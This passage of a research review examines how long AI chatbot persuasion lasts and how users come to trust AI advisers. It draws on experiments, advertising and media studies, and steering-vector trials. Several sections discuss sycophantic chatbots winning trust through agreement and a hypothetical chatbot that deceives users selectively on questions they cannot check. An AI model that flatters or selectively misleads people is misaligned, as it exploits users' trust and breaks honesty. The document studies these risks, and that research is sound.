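For a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue to participants for a legal market in kidneys, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own position. Support among people who talked to the chatbot rose by just under 0.6 points on a 9-point scale. Eighteen weeks later, those still taking part were 0.32 points above their starting level, a statistically significant rise, and Sheen concludes that the change lasted.

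The comparison with the control group is less convincing, because the difference between the two groups was no longer significant at seven or eighteen weeks. By then only 350 of the 632 participants remained, about 85 of them in the control group. Sheen's figures imply a difference of about 0.36 points at eighteen weeks, with a margin of error of about 0.5 points either way, so the effect could have vanished or lasted in full.

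| Study | What it measured | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | 11% (21% by rank) |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 102% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | About 120%, very small sample |
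| Kim and colleagues | Political polarisation | At least 4 weeks | None detectable, with one exception |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political attitudes | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 100% |
| Sheen | Support for kidney markets | 18 weeks | Just over half, but not distinguishable from zero |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Donations | About 4.5 months | None detectable |
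| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Policy attitudes, AI persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Policy attitudes, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% |

### Why conspiracy beliefs might behave differently

The effect on conspiracy beliefs was intact after two months, while most of the effect on partisan warmth had disappeared within a week. Elapsed time alone doesn't explain this difference, so the kind of belief, or the way the AI addressed it, must matter as well.

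Costello and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot could respond to each person's own reasons. Believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, so a general rebuttal may miss the point that convinced a particular person. Someone who has lost their main reason for a belief may need a new one before they return to it. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that personalisation of all kinds, including giving some models the participant's explanation of their own view, added only 0.43 points to the immediate effect on political attitudes. They didn't report whether it made the effect last longer.

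Another possible reason is that a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, which evidence can refute. Attitudes to a tax also depend on what a person values, and someone can accept every fact the AI mentions and later return to their old priorities. Kim and colleagues' results only partly fit this idea. The one effect that lasted was on a factual belief about how far participants' own party was from them on an issue. But a change about twice as large in another factual belief, about the other party's position, did not last.

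Competing messages could matter too. News and friends regularly remind people why they dislike the other party or what their own side thinks about immigration, but few people get daily reminders of why they believe a moon landing was staged, unless they belong to a community of believers. If this explanation is right, persuasion on obscure policies should last longer than persuasion on policies in the headlines. Researchers could check this by comparing issues within one follow-up. Alternatively, conspiracy beliefs may recover, but take more than two months to do so.

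### What a conversation with a stranger leaves out

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that its persuaders and participants were strangers. It notes that much persuasion by text happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, and that such relationships can make messages unusually effective. The participants had never checked the AI's answers or confided in it, so it had not earned their trust. If trust makes the same claims more convincing, the 12.9-point effect underestimates how persuasive a chatbot would be to someone who has relied on it for a year.

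Some indirect evidence suggests that trust matters. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted generative AI more at the outset changed their beliefs more, although the median estimated reduction in belief was still 9.8 points for people with minimal trust in AI. People who trust AI may be easier to persuade for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that a chatbot would become more persuasive by earning someone's trust.

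A familiar chatbot could also use what it has learned about the user. Personalisation had a small effect in the 2025 study, which suggests that this adds little, but the models in that study had at most an attitude score, a short written explanation and nine demographic and political details. A long-term companion may know which friend the user admires and what they regret, and the study did not test the effect of using such knowledge.

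The design also leaves out frequent use, since having one conversation and then no more for ten months is different from opening the same app every evening. The researchers write that real-world effects may depend on how often people talk to AI, and that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound those effects. Multi-week trials have begun to address this question. Even if a relationship doesn't increase the immediate effect, it might keep that effect from fading by giving the chatbot many chances to return to the subject.

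Other features of the design could make the results overstate everyday influence. The researchers paid participants to discuss a political issue. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, call this "captive attention" and doubt it would be easy to obtain outside a paid survey. At home, a user can change the subject or close the app. The AI also had instructions to argue for one side, unlike most people's chatbots, and nobody presented the opposing case during the conversation. Participants did encounter competing messages in the months before the follow-up, so this last objection applies less to the 1.9-point result than to the 12.9-point one.

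Attitudes may also be a poor guide to decisions. In the experiments on political action, which involved 14,779 UK adults, talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but changed behaviour mainly among those who did, so its effect on behaviour was closer to amplifying existing views than to steering people towards new ones.

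The finding that the number of claims drives persuasion may therefore not extend to decisions, even small ones such as signing a petition. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband probably doesn't lack checkable facts. Trust and encouragement could matter more in that kind of decision than in an argument about policy, but none of these experiments tested one.

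## Repeated messages, news sources and media personalities

Research on mass media can help separate the effect of repeated messages from the effect of a relationship. Advertising and television news show how repeated messages affect an audience that has no particular bond with the source. Social media creators also repeat their messages, but their followers often feel that they know the creators.

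### Repeated statements and forgotten sources

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, even without any evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of trivia statements, some true and some false, and later judge whether each statement is true in a list that mixes the old ones with new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

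The second encounter with a statement increases belief in it the most, and each later one adds less, so the effect resembles the accumulation formula with saturation. Most experiments use claims on which participants have no opinion, such as the length of a river. Someone with a settled view on abortion can judge a claim about it by much more than how easy the sentence is to read.

Private suspicions may be more vulnerable to repetition. If a companion mentions every week that the user's sister seems jealous, the claim could come to feel true just because it is familiar. The cause would be repetition rather than the user's relationship with the companion.

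People can also forget where they heard something. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed propaganda films to American soldiers and found that some opinions had shifted more after several weeks than after a few days. This became known as the sleeper effect. The standard explanation is that people at first discount a message from a source they distrust, but later remember the argument and forget that it came from that source. Later researchers often failed to reproduce the effect. It seems to require narrow conditions, such as a persuasive message and a warning about the source that comes only after people have taken in the message.

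When a user trusts an AI companion, any extra persuasion that comes from that trust should shrink once the user forgets who made the argument. However, a person who opens the same app every evening is unlikely to forget the source.

### How quickly campaign advertising fades

In January 2006, ahead of a March primary, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let researchers randomly decide when its television and radio advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how much television time it would buy each week. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes this as the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. The experiment used about $2 million of airtime, and a telephone poll reached about 1,000 registered voters every day.

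The television advertisements raised Perry's standing, but only while they were on the air. J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that his standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when they ran. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points, or practically zero. The radio advertisements had no significant effect.

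These results correspond to a weekly r of about zero in the accumulation formula. A campaign could have kept the gain of nearly 5 points by advertising every week, but the gain would not have grown, because almost none of one week's effect would have lasted into the next.

Gerber and colleagues think the rapid decay fits priming better than "on-line processing". In priming, an advertisement brings certain thoughts to mind, such as pride in Texas, and these thoughts affect people's answers until they fade. In on-line processing, people keep a running score of how much they like a candidate. An advertisement changes the score, and the change remains even after people forget the advertisement.

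The distinction also applies to chatbots. A companion could influence someone by repeatedly reminding them of the same grievance, and this influence might disappear within days if they stopped using the companion. If each conversation instead adjusted a lasting judgement, such as an opinion of a politician or a husband, the effects could accumulate. A trial that measures opinions only while people are still using the chatbot cannot distinguish the two.

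Perry's advertisements may be an extreme case. The television advertisement showed sweeping landscapes and ordinary citizens, and ended by asking viewers how proud they were of Texas, so it gave them few arguments to remember. In presidential campaigns, advertising seems to have smaller immediate effects that fade less completely. The changes in political attitudes in the experiments with one AI conversation also faded less, with more than a third remaining after a month.

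### A month of a rival news channel

Television news takes up many more hours than advertising and conveys much more information. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) studied regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and paid some of them to watch its more liberal rival CNN instead for a month in 2020. According to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022), these viewers earned $15 an hour for up to 7 hours a week, plus extra for quizzes that checked whether they had paid attention. They were therefore paid for at most about 30 hours of CNN.

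The participants seemed hard to persuade. According to *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2022), 92% of the roughly 800 participants called themselves Republicans, and participants reported watching 14 hours of Fox News a week. All of them watched less than half an hour of CNN a month. More than 300 were randomly assigned to the group that switched.

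Compared with those who stayed with Fox, the switchers liked Donald Trump less, viewed Republican politicians more negatively and supported voting by mail more. They were also less likely to think that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. But CJR notes that their party identification and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing didn't change. A month of news changed opinions about current events and people more readily than it changed long-standing commitments, as the idea of an anchored starting view would predict.

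Part of the explanation is what Broockman and Kalla call "partisan coverage filtering". Picot, who interviewed them in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes this as a network choosing what to report based on whether the information helps its side. Viewers who switched channels learned things that their usual channel had left out. A chatbot could similarly influence its users by leaving things out, much like the simulated chatbot that misled its user with selected truths.

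These viewers had a strong habit of watching Fox and almost no history with CNN, so a source can change some of people's views without having a relationship with them. But the switch may have combined the effects of watching more CNN and watching less Fox, because an hour of one could replace an hour of the other. The researchers also had to pay the viewers to watch CNN. People who like a source give it their attention without being paid, and that may be one of the main advantages of a bond.

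### Why a bond might make a message more persuasive

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that a person forms with a media figure who doesn't know them. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956, when television hosts were learning to chat to the camera as if viewers were friends. Social media creators can make the relationship seem more mutual by answering questions in live streams or making videos in response to comments. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that such bonds make creators unusually persuasive when they turn to politics.

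One reason is that people who follow a creator for recipes will also see the creator's occasional video about the minimum wage, although they would have skipped an advertisement on the same subject. Followers may also see the creator as sincere, especially if the creator has no obvious ties to a political party. And they may mentally argue back less, because they trust the creator or because the point is made through a joke or a personal story.

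Attentive people hear more messages, and people find the same message more convincing when they think the speaker is sincere or when they argue against it less in their minds. An experiment that pays everyone to watch will mostly miss the effect of attention, but it can still detect the effects of perceived sincerity and reduced counterarguing.

### Five months of following new creators

Chmel and colleagues tested these ideas during the 2024 American election campaign. In August they recruited 4,716 people aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. An algorithm recommended five creators to each person in the creator groups, based on their interests, and chance decided which kind of creator they got:

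- Political creators covered the news from a progressive and often partisan standpoint, and 77% of their videos were political.
- Mostly apolitical creators made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities, but about 20% of their videos were political. They belonged to a fellowship programme that paid them to make non-partisan videos about climate, democracy, the economy and health, with a liberal message.
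- Non-political creators served as a placebo. An AI model classified about 10% of their videos as political.

Another group received a text message and an email every two weeks with points similar to those in the fellowship videos, and a control group received nothing.

Recommendations alone did not get people to watch much, so some participants could also earn $20 every two weeks by taking quizzes on the non-political parts of the videos. The main results come from these quiz groups, which had roughly 360 people for each kind of creator. They reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group. However, they watched 9.5 times as much in weeks when a quiz was open, so some were probably preparing for the quiz rather than keeping up with someone they liked.

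The table shows how far the quiz groups moved in a liberal direction, in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. For warmth towards the Democratic Party, one standard deviation was about 32 points on a 0–100 scale, so a shift of 0.1 is about 3 points. Results in brackets were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Outcome | Mostly apolitical creators vs control group | Mostly apolitical vs non-political creators | Political creators vs control group | Political vs non-political creators |
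|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy attitudes, just before the election | (0.05) | 0.15 | (0.03) | 0.12 |
| All political positions, just before the election | (0.04) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| All political positions, January | (0.08) | (0.09) | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Donations to liberal over conservative causes, January | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The estimated effects on attitudes depend heavily on the comparison group, because people who followed non-political creators (the placebo group) became slightly more conservative than the control group before the election. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the quizzes led the placebo group to spend more time on social media, where the average content was to the right of this fairly liberal sample. If so, the placebo group is the fairer comparison, because it had the same reason to spend more time online as the people who followed progressive creators.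 If the shift was partly chance, comparing against the placebo group exaggerates the progressive creators' effect.

The donation results are more convincing because they hold in comparisons with both groups. In January, participants chose up to two of ten organisations to receive $100, knowing that the researchers would carry out 50 randomly selected choices. In the control group, 61% gave to at least one liberal cause. Mostly apolitical creators raised that share by 13 percentage points, and political creators raised it by 8. These effects and a gain in political knowledge held up best after the researchers corrected for making 94 comparisons.

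Followers of political creators were also about 6 points more likely than the placebo group to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. But they showed no similar shift in votes for the House or Senate, and Chmel and colleagues are cautious about the 6-point figure. None of the creators had a detectable effect on turnout, protest or other participation.

#### Was it the bond?

The experiment's closest test of the relationship is the comparison with people who got texts and emails, which carried a similar message without a personality attached. Just before the election, the mostly apolitical creators had moved people's overall political positions by only 0.008 standard deviations more than the texts and emails had. In January, however, the creators' followers were 7 to 8 points more likely to give to a liberal cause than people who had received the texts and emails.

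Even that difference doesn't isolate the influence of the relationship, because watching dozens of videos takes more time than reading five bullet points every two weeks, and the videos also had pictures, humour and stories.

Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy than the others. Persuasion was greatest among people who felt most connected to their creators and trusted them most. But the researchers could not assign those feelings at random, so some people may have come to like a creator because a video had persuaded them. The progressive content also seems to have had larger effects on people whose existing views it contradicted, which suggests that it changed people's views rather than strengthening views they already held.

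Chmel and colleagues also argue that trust matters by comparing amounts of political content. The mostly apolitical creators had similar effects on policy attitudes to the more political creators, with only about a quarter as much political content, so each of their political videos seems to have had a larger effect. Saturation could produce the same pattern. If each additional political video has less effect, creators who make many will have a lower average effect per video, however much their followers trust them.

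The experiment may underestimate the effect of a long relationship, since participants had known these creators for less than five months and many were watching for money. Chmel and colleagues call their results a possible lower bound for this reason. But they also cite a study by Kim and York, which found that when Instagram influencers suddenly became political after the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas war, people who had long commented on their posts disengaged. An established bond may make a message more convincing to followers who stay, but the message may drive others away. Chmel and colleagues also cite a month-long experiment with college students by Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, which found no change in attitudes.

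Some of the study's authors manage the fellowship programme that supplied the mostly apolitical creators. They helped design the experiment and interpret the results but had no access to the data, and the academic team had registered its hypotheses in advance.

### How far the comparison extends to chatbots

A creator gives every follower the same video, so a viewer who spots a weak argument usually gets no answer, whereas a chatbot can reply to the objection immediately. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs suggest that responding to a person's own reasons can be powerful even without a relationship, so chatbots may depend less than creators on an audience that doesn't argue back. If so, a bond should add little to a chatbot's influence in factual disputes.

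Memory gives a chatbot another advantage over a creator with a million followers, who can seem caring but cannot ask each of them how their mother's operation went. A chatbot with stored notes can ask, and the user may take the question as a sign of real concern. This makes the relationship less one-sided than a parasocial one, at least in the information each side has about the other. But followers can judge a creator's sincerity to some extent by observing their life and reputation for years, whereas a chatbot's user knows that a company designed its manner.

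Adapting to the user could make a chatbot more or less influential than a creator. The creators in the experiment kept to progressive positions whoever was watching. An ordinary chatbot may instead move towards the user's position, so the experiment's results apply better to a chatbot whose developer has trained it to favour one side.

Chatbots also lack fame and a shared audience. Followers of a popular creator can see that thousands of others like a video, and they can discuss it with friends who have watched it. This may make its claims seem more acceptable, but anyone can also point out an error in the comments or post a rebuttal. A chatbot's private reply gets no such endorsement, and nobody else sees its mistakes. The lack of an audience might therefore weaken a chatbot's influence on public questions, where people care what others think, and strengthen it on private suspicions that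 no one else can challenge.

The evidence on creators supports conflicting predictions about an AI companion that rarely mentions politics. When it does, its users might trust it more, as people seem to have trusted the mostly apolitical creators, or they might resent the intrusion and leave, as the loyal followers on Instagram did. Their reaction could depend largely on who raises the subject. Followers don't choose when a creator turns political, but many users bring political questions to a chatbot themselves, and they are less likely to see an answer they asked for as an intrusion.

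Chmel and colleagues explain that they did not study creators' existing followers because they would have had to persuade many creators to change the content they make a living from, and then find and survey the right followers. A chatbot company would face neither problem, because it controls the replies and knows how long each person has used the product. With users' consent, it could randomly vary whether the chatbot makes a particular argument, and compare the effect on newcomers with the effect on people who have used it for a year. People who stay for a year will differ from newcomers in other ways, so a larger effect among them would not prove that the relationship caused it. But if the effect were no larger, it would be hard to argue that familiarity makes a chatbot much more persuasive.

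## Laboratory studies of advisers consulted again and again

A creator's followers rarely learn whether a particular claim was true. In advice experiments, psychologists control how often an adviser is right and whether the person receiving the advice finds out. They then measure how much that person relies on the adviser in later rounds. These experiments usually last a single session, so they are much better at testing how people learn from a track record than at testing the effects of affection.

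### How far people move towards advice

In a judge-adviser experiment, a person estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the person moves towards the adviser, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final answer − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

If someone's own estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final answer is 124, they have moved 24 of the 60 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

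*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested good advice, for instance by calling the adviser an expert. Studies with low weights may have gone unpublished, so the true average could be somewhat lower.

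Different habits can produce the same average. An average weight of 0.4 could come from ten people who each move 40% of the way toward the advice, or from four who adopt it completely and six who ignore it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues therefore examine the strategies that produce the average in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*.

When a person and an adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best answer is halfway between their estimates. Most people stay closer to their own estimate, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

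Discounting advice reduces accuracy only slightly when the adviser is no better than the person asking. Giving the advice a weight of 0.5 would reduce the person's typical error to 71% of what it would be without advice, and a weight of 0.39 reduces it to 72%. But if the adviser's typical error is half the size of the person's, the best weight is 0.8, which reduces the error to 45%. The weight of 0.48 that people give to apparently good advisers reduces it only to 57%. People who treat a much better-informed chatbot as an equal therefore lose a lot of accuracy. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of Matt Jaquiery's 2021 Oxford thesis, defends discounting as a habit that people bring into the laboratory from everyday life, where too much trust can be very harmful.

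Bailey and colleagues also found that people discounted advice less when a question had no certain answer. When advisers were described neutrally, people gave advice a weight of 0.55 for subjective or uncertain estimates, such as sales forecasts, and 0.35 for objective ones. This suggests that people may rely on advice most where it is hardest to check, although a sales forecast is very different from a decision about a marriage.

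### How advisers gain and lose a reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form a view of an adviser quickly and revise it asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. In research on public trust, Slovic (1993) similarly argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, because bad news about nuclear power affected people's reported trust far more than good news did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

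This asymmetry doesn't have to be a bias. People may estimate reliability by counting right and wrong answers, as in the model of learned trust. If so, someone who expects an adviser to be right 90% of the time should lower that expectation nine times as much after an error as they raise it after a correct answer, because an expectation that high has little room to rise.

People's existing attitudes also affect how they react to news. Someone who already dislikes genetically modified food may treat bad news about it as confirmation, while someone who trusts the industry may dismiss the same news. In two surveys, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found evidence that people's reactions depended on both their initial trust in the nuclear or food industry and whether the news was good or bad. These surveys asked about institutions, so they are only indirect evidence about a personal adviser.

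### When nobody reveals the right answer

People can sometimes recognise a good adviser without learning the correct answers. Participants in one of Yaniv and Kleinberger's tasks did this while guessing when historical events happened, with advisers who gave both a best guess and a range. A very wide range suggests that the adviser doesn't know, and some guesses are obviously wrong, such as 1450 for the signing of the American constitution.

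People can also use an adviser's confidence and agreement to judge accuracy. In a 2021 study, Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung found that people without feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This rule is sensible for people who are usually right, since another person who is usually right will often agree with them, but it fails badly when the adviser is a flatterer.

Suppose a user is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions. An independent expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with the user on 66% of them. A sycophantic chatbot that always repeats the user's answer will agree on 100%, although it is right only 70% of the time. If the user judges advisers by how often they agree with him or her, the chatbot will seem more reliable than the expert. Without feedback on which answers were right, the chatbot could gain trust over time without ever telling the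 user anything new.

### From algorithm aversion to language models

Before ChatGPT, research on advice from computers seemed to conflict. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including its mistakes, became less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. Both findings can be true if people start with high expectations of computers and react strongly when they see one make a mistake.

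Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested advisers that could argue for their answers, unlike the algorithms in the studies above, which only produced numbers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. The researchers told GPT-4.5 whether to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer, and warned participants that it might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

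The table shows how often the AI persuaded participants in that last conversation, across three experiments with 671 students in total. In the experiments with feedback, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
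| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants who got feedback relied less on an AI that had misled them, but four wrong answers made no detectable difference to those who got none (the gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be chance). Participants without feedback resisted some false claims in the early conversations, but this didn't make them more sceptical of the AI in the last one.

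Even with feedback, attitudes and behaviour could differ. In the first experiment, students rated their likelihood of following the consistently wrong AI's advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7, although it had just persuaded 61% of them.

#### Did a good record increase trust?

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, whom the researchers recruited online and gave the same instructions. Everyone who received advice got feedback. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, and human advisers persuaded 50%. After four right answers, the figures were 90% and 51%, and neither rise was statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and then lose it, so a good record mostly preserves that initial trust.

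The 83% baseline may be too high, because the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last ones. In a fairer comparison that the researchers had not planned in advance, GPT-5's success rate rose from 74% to 90% after four right answers, a barely significant gain of 16 points. After two right and two wrong answers, its success rate in the last conversation was 55%, a drop of 19 points. This fits the idea that errors count for more than successes, although the gain could not have exceeded 26 points from a baseline of 74%.

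Human advisers' records mattered much less. They succeeded 51% of the time after four right answers and 45% after two, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Alternatively, human advisers may have explained even the right answers so badly that they got little credit for them. They said something false in 35% of the conversations where they were arguing for the truth, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

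#### Reliability or rapport?

The third experiment also tested whether the effect of a good record depended on conversation. Some participants saw only a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving reasons. When given feedback, they followed the last hint 25% of the time after four right hints and 6% after four wrong ones. Hints were less persuasive than conversations overall, but a good record increased the odds of persuasion by a similar amount for both.

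People therefore seem to learn whether an AI's answers are reliable without needing a personal bond, much as they would with a thermometer. However, a good record had a larger effect in conversation on a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, and that difference was barely significant. The conversations were also too short to create much of a bond, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment.

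Flattery might add to the effect of the record. Across the experiments, the odds that the AI would succeed were about 2.5 times as high when its opening message flattered the participant. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so this difference could partly reflect differences in the participants' own opening messages, although the researchers adjusted for several features of those messages.

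### The quiz experiments

People pay more attention to an adviser's mistakes when those mistakes cost them money. In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions and could earn money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with one of 354 human persuaders. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

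| | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Chose it when it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose it when it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell to 55.1%. The human persuaders changed accuracy in the same directions, but by less.

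Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders. Claude's success then fell by about one point per question, while the human persuaders' success did not change significantly. By the tenth question, Claude's lead was about 4 points. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead of the earlier human persuaders and lost about 0.8 points per question. Averaged over the quiz, DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

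Quiz takers seem to have become more suspicious because they noticed errors. Claude's success fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but by only 0.45 points when it argued for right ones, a drop that could have been chance. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it later followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who are hard to persuade are more likely to have that experience, which could explain some of the gap. But the same gap for human persuaders was less than one point, which makes that explanation less likely.

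Another possibility is that people got used to the AI's style. Liu and colleagues had another AI model count repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical devices. The counts were much higher in the chats with Claude and DeepSeek than in those with people. But if participants were simply tired of the style, they should have become less receptive to the right answers too. All these analyses of how persuasion changed over the quiz were exploratory.

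Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became less trusting when they noticed the adviser's errors, while Jones and colleagues' participants became less trusting only when they received feedback. The quiz takers may have been more alert because they had money at stake and answered more questions. Real users probably fall somewhere between the two groups, since they sometimes lose money by following bad advice but rarely get ten chances in a row to catch the same adviser in a mistake.

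### Would users catch a manipulative chatbot?

These results suggest that a company could keep users' trust by making its chatbot accurate on questions they can check, and would risk losing it if they caught the chatbot manipulating them. That risk gives the company a reason not to manipulate users, but the protection has large gaps.

Trust in an AI adviser can survive repeated errors. After an AI made four errors in a row, each followed by the correct answer, it still persuaded 61% of students on a question they were unsure about, and being unsure is why many people consult chatbots.

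Manipulation could also be rare. In the quiz, Claude argued for the wrong answer about half of the time, which gave people many chances to notice. Suppose instead that a chatbot gives slanted answers only on political questions, and a user has a 1% chance of detecting each one. The user would have to receive 69 slanted answers to have an even chance of detecting at least one. With a 5% chance of detection, the number would be 14. People often cannot check moral and personal advice at all, so it resembles the experiments without feedback, in which a record of errors made no difference.

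Someone is much more likely to notice slanted answers when an assistant has many users. If a million people each receive one slanted answer and 1% of them notice, 10,000 people have evidence of it, and some may tell journalists. Public exposure is probably a stronger deterrent than any one user's vigilance. However, it works only if people who noticed nothing themselves believe the reports, and the research on trust in industries suggests that people who already trust a product may discount bad news about it.

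People may also accept that an answer was wrong but excuse it as a mistake. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, one AI was always wrong because the researchers had told it to argue for false answers. Participants rated error and deliberate deception almost equally likely as explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a 7-point scale). None of these experiments involved people who had used the same chatbot for months, who might be more inclined to see a wrong answer as a mistake.

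As the model of learned trust implies, a long good record is a reason to excuse an occasional error. But it does not help rule out selective manipulation. If a company designed a chatbot to mislead people only on questions they never check, its record on the questions they do check would be as good as an honest chatbot's, so users could not tell the two apart by those records.

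## Chatbot trials over several weeks that measure beliefs

Most advice experiments end too soon for a relationship to form. In spring 2025, two research teams had people return to the same chatbot for four weeks and measured some of their beliefs. In one trial, people who talked to a friendly chatbot ended up more inclined to think that AI is conscious. In the other, people who discussed subjects such as climate change with a chatbot mostly stayed as convinced of their own arguments as before.

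### How researchers controlled a chatbot's friendliness

Kirk and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to vary how relationship-seeking a chatbot was without changing much else about it. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets researchers download and modify.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies towards a particular trait:

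steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with an impersonal one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made impersonal ones more likely. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how strongly the vector is applied. At λ = 1 the chatbot is at its warmest and most personal, at λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as this one at λ = 0.28.

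Kirk and colleagues steered the model rather than using the simpler method of instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can talk a model out of such instructions. In simulated conversations, users asked for a different style halfway through, for example by asking a cold chatbot to talk like a close friend. Models that relied on instructions changed by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model changed by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and that its replies stayed coherent.

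The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but the friendlier versions would still have been more sycophantic. Any effect of friendliness in these trials may therefore be partly due to sycophancy.

### Twenty conversations or one

For the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey five weeks later. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

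Within each study, they randomly assigned three things:

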